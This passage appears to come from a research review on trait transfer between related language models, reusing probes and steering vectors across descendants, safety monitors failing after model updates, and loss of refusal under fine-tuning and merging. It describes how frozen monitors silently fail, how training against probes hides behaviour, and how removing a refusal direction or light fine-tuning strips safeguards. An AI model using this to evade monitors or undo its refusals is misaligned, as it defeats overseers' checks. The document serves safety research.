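| Random starting weights, but not text collection | 37% | 2.1 |
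| Text collection, but not random starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Shared initialization is therefore not necessary in either sense. Preferences passed between Pythia models that shared neither random weights nor data order in 5,010 of 26,879 runs, when chance would rarely produce more than 586 successes. They also passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, in 14% of runs. Cloud and colleagues may have missed effects this small because they used as few as five runs per comparison.

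A shared pretrained checkpoint still helped by far the most. The table overstates the benefit of shared random weights in Pythia because dogs, the easiest animal to pass on, made up over half of the runs in the "random starting weights" row but only a quarter of those in the "neither" row. For dogs alone, the success rate was 54% with shared random weights and 14% with neither, and the median gains were 10.4 and 5.6 points. For pigs, the median gain was 0.4 points in both groups. When Tang and colleagues matched the animals and settings and counted every run, sharing random weights gave a small but real advantage, averaging 2.2 points.

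In OLMo, none of the differences among the three groups without a shared checkpoint was statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the Pythia result, because the OLMo models with the same random weights were trained on different text. Shared random weights may help only if pretraining is similar enough to preserve what the models had in common. The OLMo tests also covered fewer models and just one animal, the elephant.

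Models can lose that common ground even when they are trained almost identically. Tang and colleagues retrained a Pythia model from the same random weights, on the same data in the same order, but on different hardware. Preferences passed between the copy and the original only about as well as between models that had seen the data in different orders, presumably because small numerical differences had accumulated over 143,000 training steps. For this kind of transfer, sharing random weights and a training recipe is a poor substitute for starting from the same finished checkpoint.

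Some models are also simply better teachers or better students than others. The researchers passed preferences between checkpoints from different points in one model's pretraining, and found that a short formula predicted the results well:

transfer ≈ (teacher's strength) × (student's receptiveness) + (bonus for nearby checkpoints)

Across 13 sets of Pythia checkpoints, this explained at least 95% of the variation. The abilities to teach and to learn developed at different times, so a checkpoint could be a good teacher but a poor student. Weak transfer between two models may therefore mean that one is a poor teacher or the other a poor student, even if they would do well with other partners.

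The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. Transfer may be weaker in practical distillation, where a developer would normally stop training before the student got that much worse.

### When the student sees the teacher's probabilities

In the experiments above, Tang and colleagues trained the students only on the numbers the teacher generated. Distillation can also use "soft labels", the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. In their soft-label version, the student continued passages of ordinary text, and training moved its probabilities towards the teacher's at each token. A filter excluded any continuation that mentioned an animal.

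With soft labels, pairs with the same pretrained checkpoint no longer did better than the rest. Every Pythia student favoured the target animal more than its control did, whether or not it shared random weights or data order with the teacher. In a wider test with a preference for bears, the preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. In 13 of the 30, the student learned the preference more strongly from the other model than from a teacher made from its own checkpoint.

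The likely reason is that soft labels can reveal the preference explicitly even when the text does not. After the teacher learned to favour bears, bear-related words appeared among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as before. When the researchers limited training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and left out animal names, transfer fell sharply. Some transfer remained when teacher and student came from the same checkpoint, but almost none occurred from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to the 410-million-parameter one.

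A shared pretrained checkpoint helps most when the student has to learn a trait from indirect evidence, such as a slightly unusual choice of numbers. It matters much less when the trait is evident in the teacher's output probabilities (soft labels), because an unrelated model can learn from those too. A developer who distils from another company's model therefore can't rely on the models having different starting checkpoints to keep unwanted traits out, especially when using soft labels, and filtering the text won't remove the information in the probabilities.

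## Do tools for reading one model work on its relatives?

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. Weights stay fixed after training, but activations change with every input, so they can reveal what the model is computing at that moment. Researchers have several tools for reading or changing them:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that works on the activations *h* at one layer. It calculates a score, w · h + b, and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold. Developers can use probes as cheap safety monitors, for example to detect harmful requests.
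- A steering vector, as in the work on subliminal learning, shifts the activations to change behaviour. Researchers often find one by subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, which gives a refusal direction. Adding it makes a chat model refuse more often, and removing it makes the model refuse less.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a direction, or feature, and many features match recognizable concepts.

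Probes need labelled examples and autoencoders need a lot of computing, so fitting them once on a base model and reusing them on its descendants would save work. Whether this works depends on the tool. On a descendant, a probe must still separate the two kinds of input it was trained to distinguish, an autoencoder must still reconstruct the activations, and a steering vector must still change what the model does.

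### How fine-tuning can move a direction

Related models mostly keep the same coordinates, so a direction in a base model usually has a similar meaning in its chat version. If fine-tuning changes the activations by Δh, the score of a linear probe with weights w changes by w · Δh. The score stays the same when Δh is at right angles to w, however large Δh is.

Suppose the activations have just two coordinates, and a probe flags any prompt whose first coordinate is at least 1.

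| Effect of fine-tuning | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | What the probe flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | Harmful prompts |
| Rotates the difference by 30 degrees | (0, 0) | (1.7, 1) | Harmful prompts |
| Shrinks the difference | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0) | Nothing |
| Shifts all activations | (1.5, 0) | (3.5, 0) | Everything |

Harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones in every row, so the information survives even where the threshold fails.

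Fine-tuning can also leave a direction in place but change how the model uses it. Lee and colleagues (2024), cited in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that preference training against toxic text did not remove the vectors that promote toxicity, but taught the model to bypass them. Finding an old direction in a new model is therefore weak evidence that the old behaviour remains.

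### Probes usually keep their ranking

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained harm probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two descendants of each. The descendants were the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from the same base on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of prompts that pairs harmless questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with harmful ones that use the same alarming words.

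The measure was AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models, and moving them to a descendant changed the AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027. On prompts from another source, the change was between −0.015 and +0.053.

Yet fine-tuning had rotated the direction from harmless to harmful prompts by 17 to 35 degrees. If rotation by an angle θ were the only source of loss, a probe would keep cos θ of the separation between the two classes, or 82% to 86% in the reasoning models. It actually kept 88% to 98%, probably because some of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's direction. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts. The angle between two models' directions is therefore a poor predictor of whether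 a probe still works.

A probe's faults can also transfer. At their default threshold, the base probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded dangerous, and 38% to 68% when used on the reasoning models. Tsatsos did not test whether the models acted on what the probes detected.

Probes can reveal information that a chat model refuses to give. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) trained probes to predict a base model's answers, then compared the probes' predictions on the chat version with answers that jailbreaks had extracted from it. According to Tsatsos, such probes often transferred to the chat version.

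### Reconstruction and causal effects

One test of an autoencoder replaces a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much of the model's predictive ability remains. Tsatsos reports results from Kissane and colleagues (2024), who applied an autoencoder trained on the base model to the chat version of Mistral-7B. It preserved 98.85% by this measure, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model itself. But the same approach poorly reconstructed activations from the chat version of an early Gemma model.

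A feature's role can change even when reconstruction is good. Tsatsos also cites Galichin and colleagues (2026), who found that base-model autoencoders reconstructed chat activations 7% to 8% worse across three model families, and that the shared features activated in different patterns. A researcher who reuses the dictionary may need to check its labels again. Compression seems to do less damage. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights in the main layers of two models and found that the original autoencoders still worked, with a slight loss.

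Steering is a stricter test because the direction has to affect behaviour. Du and colleagues compared directions for truthfulness and refusal in base models and their fine-tuned versions. The truthfulness directions were very similar, and one from the base model could also steer the fine-tuned model. The refusal directions were different. Those from chat models worked in base models, but those from base models had little effect in chat models.

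The asymmetry was reversed for factual knowledge. Du and colleagues copied activations from one model as it processed a true statement into the other as it processed a false one, then checked whether the second model's answer changed. Copying from base to fine-tuned models almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. This is probably because pretraining establishes factual knowledge and chat training adds to it, whereas refusal develops largely during chat training.

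A single direction also describes refusal incompletely. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them made the models refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Removing the main safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left 30% to 50% of refusals for other reasons, such as missing information. A direction transferred to a new model could therefore pass a steering test and still miss much of how that model refuses.

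### Separately trained models need a translation

The same direction can mean different things in two models that don't share a checkpoint. Tsatsos cites a test by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on models with hidden triggers for harmful behaviour. A direction that detected the triggers worked across models built on the same base, but not across models built on different bases.

Researchers can sometimes learn a translation by running both models on the same text. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained a linear map with an offset between one layer of model A and one of model B:

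h_B ≈ h_A P + b

For each pair of models, the researchers trained two maps between the models' activations, one in each direction. They penalized the maps when converting activations to the other model and back did not return the originals. The models in each pair came from the same family but differed in size, so they shared training data but not a pretrained checkpoint.

In one test, GPT-2 small ran the first half of its layers, the map translated the resulting activations, and GPT-2 medium finished the computation. The loss was 3.08, almost the same as the small model's 3.07 but worse than the medium model's 2.77. The two models therefore had much in common, but the translation could not add what the small model lacked.

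The other tools gave mixed results. A probe from a 70-million-weight Pythia model performed about as well on the 160-million-weight model as one trained on that model. The GPT-2 autoencoder did much worse after translation, leaving 39% of the variation in the activations unexplained, compared with 11% in its original model. Still, training a new Pythia autoencoder from a translated one took 30% to 50% less computing to reach high accuracy.

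Steering vectors varied most. Chen and colleagues made vectors that cause a model to answer English prompts in other languages, then moved them from a Gemma model with 2 billion weights to one with 9 billion. Without steering, the larger model almost never answered in these languages.

| Language | Answers in that language, larger model's own vector | Answers in that language, transferred vector |
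|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Danish | 65% | 14% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

Languages that were common in a sample of web text tended to transfer better. The French result also shows that a model's own vector is not always the best one, so comparing a transferred vector only with a weak one of the model's own can make the transfer look better than it is. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they never trained their maps on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat.

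### When an activation shift equals a weight change

A fine-tuned model differs from its parent in its weights, while a steered model has the same weights but altered activations. For a layer that computes Wh, changing the weights by ΔW adds ΔWh to the output, and shifting the activations by δ adds Wδ. The effects are equal when:

Wδ = ΔWh

Suppose a model's output is a weight W times an activation h. If W is 2 and h is 3, raising W by 0.2 adds 0.6 to the output, and so does raising h by 0.3. But if h is 5, raising W by 0.2 adds 1.0, while raising h by 0.3 still adds only 0.6. The shift in h would have to be 0.1 × h to match the weight change on every input, so a fixed steering vector is a more limited edit than a weight change.

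Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, extended this comparison to the feed-forward blocks of modern transformers. These blocks compute hidden activity *m* and then multiply it by an output matrix W_d. To first order, changes to the earlier matrices act like shifts to the block's input. A change to W_d adds a term, ΔW_d m, that a shift after the block can include but an input shift does not reproduce. In the Llama model they examined, the feed-forward output also made up only 40% to 70% of the size of the whole layer's output. They therefore placed the shift at the end of the layer, where it can also cover changes to attention.

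Training input-dependent shifts there brought average accuracy to within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, while training 0.04% as many parameters. The conference abstract of *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* gives a range of 0.4% to 1.5%. The equivalence holds only for small changes. Even with input-dependent shifts, the two methods can express different functions. A weight change can alter what a block adds to the residual stream without changing what was already there, while a shift after the addition affects both together.

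The conversion can also run from weights to activations. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, measured how fast each activation changes as the strength *s* of a fine-tuned add-on rises from zero, then averaged the result over many inputs to get a steering vector. For any one input, the first-order error is at most:

½ × C × s²

Here C is an upper limit on the total curvature of the activations with respect to *s*. Averaging over inputs adds a second error, which is larger when the effect varies more between prompts. Both errors limit how well a fixed vector can approximate the change between a parent and its child.

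### Reading a trait from a weight difference

If fine-tuning mostly pushes activations in one direction, that direction may be visible in the weights themselves. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, tested this on students that had picked up a preference from number sequences, using a method they call the weight lens:

1. Find a direction τ for each candidate word from the base model's activations.
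2. Take the changes ΔW that fine-tuning made to the matrices that write to the residual stream.
3. Score each word by adding up ‖τᵀΔW‖² over those matrices.

For an input of length 1, ‖τᵀΔW‖ is the most that the weight change ΔW can add along the word's direction. A high score therefore means fine-tuning gave the model a strong way to write that concept into its activations. The method needs the parent's weights, but not the training data or any answers from the student. It also relies on the parent's word directions keeping their meaning in the student.

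In a search of 12,688 English words, the correct animal or colour ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all 30. The misses were close, with "kitten" ranking first for the cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student. When the choice was limited to 30 animals or colours, the lens identified the right one for 25 students, compared with 17 for the best method based on the students' answers.

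Some word always ranks first, even when a student has no hidden trait. To detect whether a student had one, Amjith and colleagues compared each word's score with its usual range in ten students of an ordinary teacher. This almost perfectly separated the students with hidden traits from those without.

The lens was less reliable when the teacher hated something. The hated animal or colour never appeared in the top ten, and negative words such as "coward" ranked highest. When the candidates were phrases such as "hate owl" and the score was modified, the correct phrase ranked first for 11 of 19 students. An auditor must therefore include a good description of the trait among the candidates, which is much harder for a complex goal than for a favourite animal. Most of the experiments used small LoRA add-ons to one model, and long fine-tuning on varied data could leave a difference that is much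 harder to read.

### Can a parent's safety monitor be trusted on its child?

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes on two chat models after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores weights with less precision, lowered the probes' AUC by 0.05 or more in 2% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning did so in 43%, and LoRA on a quantized model in 54%. The results also depended on what the probe was meant to detect.

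| Probe | Typical AUC before the update | Cases where AUC fell by at least 0.05 | Cases where AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 36% | 4% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21% | 4% |
| Requests a model should refuse | 0.99 | 8% | 0% |

These results look worse than Tsatsos's, but the most stable probe in the table used XSTest, the same prompts Tsatsos trained on. Duan also tested six fixed layers, while Tsatsos chose the layers where the classes separated best. A good result for one probe at one layer therefore gives little reason to trust other probes or layers.

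The information was usually still present in the updated models. In a sample of cases, new probes trained on those models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels by running both models on the same prompts and learning a map from the updated model's activations back to the parent's. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this met his standard of recovering half the loss or reaching an AUC of 0.70.

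A monitor can fail even when its AUC stays steady, as in the earlier example where fine-tuning shifted every score. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then checked them after public model updates. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, though AUC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any case. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations would cause a rise that large.

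The developer can correct the false-alarm rate without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold. Checking how many harmful prompts the monitor still catches requires labelled harmful examples. Learning a map back to the parent does not replace this recalibration. One version of the map preserved AUC but left the false-alarm rate at least 1.5 times too high or too low in all 27 of Shire and Kim's tests.

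Duan recommends retesting monitors after any fine-tuning, and the evidence supports doing so even for close relatives. Retesting matters most when developers use the probe's score as a training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behaviour continues, so a lower score is weak evidence that the model has become safer.

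## Does safety survive further fine-tuning?

Developers often fine-tune a chat model after its maker has trained it to refuse harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that this can weaken refusal even when the new data are harmless. It found that a single pass through Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with answers, raised a chat model's share of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% (cited in Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*). Deliberately harmful data did more damage with far fewer examples.

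### Losses in newer models

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The shortest runs went through 100 Alpaca examples five times, which took only 25 training steps. The attack success rates below come from a fixed list of harmful prompts. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%.

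| Model and method | Attack success: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

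Llama lost 14 points on MMLU after 100 examples and scored close to chance after 5,000, although Guo and colleagues describe the loss of ability as mild. A developer who tested that model would probably discard it. The LoRA result for Llama is more worrying in practice, because after 5,000 examples the model answered almost half of the harmful requests but kept nearly all its knowledge, so ordinary tests would not have revealed a problem.

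Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent the loss. Training on 10,000 examples of refusal lowered both models' attack success rates to 0%, but fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised them to 60% for Llama and 68% for Qwen. A perfect refusal score is therefore a poor guide to how well refusal will survive further fine-tuning. Choosing the Alpaca examples whose training gradients were least similar to those of harmful data helped somewhat, lowering the attack success rate for the standard Llama chat model from 76% to 53%.

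How much fine-tuning weakens refusal depends heavily on the type of data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers seven chat models, each fine-tuned three times per dataset with LoRA. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, typically adding 22 percentage points to the share of harmful requests answered. Datasets for a single narrow task mostly changed that share by a few points. The exception was a set of school mathematics problems, which added 23 to 35 points in one OLMo model. Runs that differed only in their random seed were a median of 5 points apart and sometimes as many as 26, so a good result from one run does not show that a dataset is safe.

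Preference training can also reduce refusal. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), two versions of a model, trained on different data late in pretraining, went through the same preference training. Refusal fell by 9.1 points in the version given ordinary web text and by 6.8 points in the version given safety-related text.

### Is reinforcement learning gentler?

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in mathematics or code. The share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3 percentage points. It rose by 25 percentage points in two models trained to imitate worked reasoning.

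The average understates the loss of safety from reinforcement learning, because three of the six models trained this way started from base models, which had no chat training to lose. The other three started from chat models, and all got slightly worse on the largest test, a set of 1,000 harmful prompts. The 32-billion-weight model went from 9.9% harmful answers to 15.7%. The two imitation-trained models, which started from the same chat model, reached 27.5% and 50.3%. Reinforcement learning still seems to reduce safety much less than imitation training, although the imitation-trained models also learned from different data.

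Cho and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. Let *r* be a possible line of response to a prompt and *g*(*r*) its chance of earning the reward. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, the ideal trained model has:

new probability of *r* ∝ old probability of *r* × exp(*g*(*r*) / β)

If a response's chance of reward is independent of its safety, this reweighting leaves the average safety unchanged. But the formula treats each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same weights for every prompt. Training on mathematics can therefore still change its answers to harmful requests. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that after training on harmless reasoning tasks, a model's reasoning can lead it to abandon a refusal.

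### The safety basin

One explanation for these losses is that fine-tuning moves a model out of a safe region of weight space. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) introduced the term "safety basin" for such a region. *AsFT* (2025) defines a safety basin as the region around a model's weights, along random directions, where the attack success rate stays below a chosen limit.

Chen and colleagues looked for basins by counting successes instead of measuring a smooth loss. For safety, they counted how many requests on a fixed harmful list the model handled safely. This choice affects the shape they found, because the score can stay flat while the model gets closer to complying. Suppose a model always writes its most likely next token, and a refusal has a probability of 0.95. If noise in the weights lowers that to 0.6, the loss on the refusal rises from 0.05 to 0.51 nats, but the model still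 refuses. Below about 0.5, it may suddenly comply. Chen and colleagues argue that this threshold doesn't fully explain the basin, because noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B worded their refusals differently and still refused.

They moved each model's weights in three kinds of direction:

- A random direction, made by drawing a separate random number for every weight.
- The worst direction, which an optimizer found by searching for the move of a given length that did the most damage.
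- A fine-tuning direction, which runs from the original model towards a fine-tuned version and continues past it.

Scores stayed almost constant for some distance along random directions before collapsing, but they collapsed at the first step along the worst direction. The flat region, or basin, was wider in larger models. Qwen2.5-32B's was nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's, and the 0.5B model barely had one. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the safety basin was about as wide as the basin for general knowledge, but in a Mistral model it was much narrower. Chen and colleagues infer that Mistral may lose its safety more easily in fine-tuning, but this remains a prediction because they compared fine-tuning directions only in Qwen2.5-7B.

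No one can test every direction, so the paper uses a statistical bound. Based on 100,000 random samples, it gives 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged when the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01. The basin's existence is better established than its size, because the paper elsewhere gives the noise level as 0.003 or 0.03, and its table of raw scores shows coding ability falling to zero at 0.006.

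The three fine-tuning cases gave different results:

- Alibaba's own long-context version of the model stood for training on data similar to the original. Its direction looked much like a random one, and safety held across the basin.
- One pass through Alpaca gave a narrower and steeper basin.
- A few steps on harmful data gave a direction in which safety collapsed quickly while knowledge, mathematics and coding survived.

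Another comparison used two sets of programming examples, one with secure code and one with hidden security flaws. General knowledge was preserved equally well in both directions, but safety failed much sooner in the insecure-code direction.

### Why distance is a poor guide

Suppose a model has a million weights and stays safe as long as its first weight changes by less than 0.1. A random move of length 50 changes each weight by about 0.05, so the model stays safe about 95% of the time. A move of length 0.2 that changes only the first weight is 250 times shorter but makes the model unsafe.

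The distances that Chen and colleagues measured from the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B show how much this matters.

| Move | Distance |
|---|---|
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 (their basin size) | 251 |
| To the long-context version | 152 |
| To the base model | 26 |
| One pass through Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.1 |
| Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| A few steps on harmful data | 0.07 |
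| Region in which their proof guarantees safety | 0.01 |

The long-context version moved almost 50 times as far as the Alpaca model, but in a much safer direction. Chen and colleagues note that all these models are within the basin's radius of 251 and say this supports the claim that fine-tuning inside the basin preserves abilities. The base model is a counterexample to the same claim about safety. It is only 26 units from the chat model, but on Cho and colleagues' largest test it gave harmful answers to 26% of prompts, compared with 14% for the chat model.

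The claim that a model stays safe inside the basin is true by definition if "inside the basin" means that measured safety has stayed high. It is false if the phrase means closer to the safety-tuned model than the radius found with random noise, because the base model is that close and is not safe. The basin is wide in most directions and extremely narrow in a few, so one radius cannot describe it.

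The graphs of fine-tuning directions also need careful interpretation. If they used the same steps as the random test, the first step was about 42 units long, or 13 times the total distance the model moved during Alpaca fine-tuning. Most of each graph would then show points well beyond the model a developer would use.

### What the basin theory proves

Chen and colleagues do prove a limit on the damage from any fine-tuning, including the worst direction. Let *p* be the average safety score of the original model when its weights carry random noise of standard deviation σ, and let *d* be the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. After fine-tuning, the average score with the same noise is at least:

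Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d* / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *p* is 0.9 and σ is 0.003, a move of length 0.003 leaves a guaranteed score of 61%. For the Alpaca model's move of length 3.1, the guarantee is practically zero. Noise of 0.003 in each of seven billion weights adds up to a length of 251, but the proof has to allow for a move that is entirely in the worst direction. The guarantee applies to noisy copies of the fine-tuned model, but a developer would normally release the model without the noise.

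Chen and colleagues rely on the conjecture that ordinary fine-tuning should do no more damage than random noise, because it is meant to improve the model. But the training loss measures only performance on the new data, so it can keep falling on Alpaca while the model stops refusing harmful requests.

Their own measurements also count against the conjecture, at least when noise and fine-tuning are compared at equal distance. They trained a small GPT-2 model and tracked its loss on ordinary text, which started at 3.05 nats. The largest random noise raised the loss to 7.41. Fine-tuning on a different collection of web text moved the weights only a hundredth as far but raised the loss to 8.53. The experiments do support a weaker claim, that models trained to withstand random noise forget less in later fine-tuning. After training that added noise to the weights, Alpaca fine-tuning raised the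 loss on ordinary text by 0.40 nats instead of 0.55. This experiment did not test refusal.

### How training finds the sensitive directions

Harmless training often changes a model's weights in directions that damage safety, which is surprising if only a few directions are dangerous. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that a random change to the weights would almost always miss these sensitive directions. With *n* weights and *k* sensitive directions, about *k*/*n* of the change's squared length falls in the sensitive directions. For seven billion weights and a thousand sensitive directions, that is one part in seven million.

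Training is not random, however, and its direction changes along the way. Let *g* be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H the matrix of its second derivatives. After a short training time *t*, the weights have moved by about:

−*t* × *g* + ½ × *t*² × H*g*

Even if *g* is at right angles to every sensitive direction, H*g* may not be. Movement along the sensitive directions then grows with *t*², and the loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, or *t*⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by about 16. This could explain why refusal sometimes seems to hold and then fail suddenly. It also suggests that blocking the sensitive directions once, before training starts, is not enough.

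Springer and colleagues call the damage inevitable, but their proof assumes that H*g* points into the sensitive directions, and checking this in a large model required too much computation. In their experiments, the damage depended on the model and the data. A judge model scored answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. LoRA training on 100 mathematics problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 1.24 to 3.63, while Llama-3.2-3B's score barely changed, from 1.11 to 1.10. A simpler measure of overlap with the sensitive directions separated most of the dangerous datasets from the safe ones when all the weights were trained, but did not work well for LoRA.

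*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other explanations, including "elasticity", the idea that models quickly revert towards their pretrained behaviour because pretraining used far more data than safety training. Qwen's chat model is a short distance from its base model, which would make reverting easy.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

Another explanation for why fine-tuning weakens safety concerns the model's responses rather than its weights. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, on which all later tokens depend. This weakness is known as shallow alignment. Suppose a model opens with a refusal for 98% of harmful requests, and the rest of each response follows from its opening. Attacks then succeed about 2% of the time. If fine-tuning on helpful answers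 cuts refusing openings to 30%, the success rate rises to about 70%, even though the model continues from any given opening as it did before.

Guo and colleagues found good evidence for this. They tested the Llama model that had been trained on 10,000 extra refusal examples and had then lost much of its safety when fine-tuned on Alpaca. Making it begin every answer with a fixed apology reduced its attack success rate from 60% to 2%. In the version with only 256 extra examples, the rate fell from 86% to 35%, so the opening was only part of the problem in that model.

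The damaged models also still seemed to recognize harm. Guo and colleagues found that the internal signal for refusing kept rising through the layers, but the signal for complying rose higher. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that fine-tuning suppressed refusal but left harm detection intact. A probe for harmful requests can therefore keep working after the model has stopped refusing them.

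Guo and colleagues locate the fault in the final layer, because copying that layer's activations from the safe model restored 97% of the preference for refusing. This is weak evidence, because almost nothing happens between the final layer and the choice of token, so copying its activations would restore the preference wherever the damage had occurred.

Other work suggests that alignment is shallower in what the model does than in what it detects. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through harmful answers. The activations at that marker separated harmful from harmless content more clearly the further the answer had gone. The depth of alignment also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly preference training suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Average suppression between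 the 20th and 100th tokens was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with training in planned stages. The staged models also resisted attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer better.

The two accounts are compatible. A small set of weight directions may control the opening tokens, so a short move along them could flip an entire answer while most random moves would not. But the accounts suggest different precautions. The basin account suggests limiting how far the weights move or widening the basin. The 2024 paper on shallow alignment proposes a fine-tuning loss that limits changes to the probabilities of the first few tokens. This protects the behaviour directly, so the developer doesn't need to know which weights produce it.

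## Does safety survive merging?

A merged model inherits the effects of each parent's training, including any that weakened refusal. In 2024, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues showed in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* that one misaligned parent can make a merged model less safe, even if its other parents are well aligned. To prevent this, they generated synthetic safety data and used it to optimize each merge. They judged safety from answers to a fixed list of prompts, as most researchers did then. More recently, researchers have also tested merged models against attacks, and some models that look safe on a fixed list do badly in these tests.

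### Adding one skill to a chat model

In August 2026, Ma and colleagues reported results for 120 merged models. They made each one by adding one of two task vectors to the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B. One vector came from a short fine-tuning run on mathematics problems, and the other from a public "uncensored" copy of the chat model with its refusal direction removed. They used four merging methods, including task addition and TIES, each at five strengths from 0.2 to 1.0.

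The table shows attack success rates for task addition on a fixed list of 400 harmful requests.

| Chat model | Before merging | Mathematics, strength 0.6 | Mathematics, strength 1.0 | Uncensored, strength 0.6 | Uncensored, strength 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 10.0% | 10.7% | 46.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 7.7% | 7.5% | 30.7% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 65.0% | 65.2% | 59.0% | 65.2% |

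The mathematics vector did not raise the attack success rate of Qwen or Llama at any strength, while the uncensored vector raised both steadily. Mistral already answered almost half of the harmful requests, and both vectors made it less safe. Ma and colleagues infer that a weakly aligned model can lose safety in any merge, but one such model is not enough to establish a rule.

The mathematics vector probably didn't make Qwen and Llama safer either. Most of the apparent improvement came from requests for copyrighted text. The two judges counted some of the answers to these requests as harmful, but a stricter check found that none of them reproduced the copyrighted text.

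The four merging methods gave attack success rates within 3.5 percentage points of each other, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the task vector matters, not the method. But each merge contained only one task vector, so TIES had no conflicting signs to resolve, and task addition at a strength of 1.0 recreated the fine-tuned model. The uncensored copy of Qwen answered 61% of the harmful requests before merging, and the four full-strength merges answered 60% to 61%. These experiments are therefore closer to tests of fine-tuning at reduced strength than to tests of how several specialized models combine.

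### Similar scores, different resistance to attack

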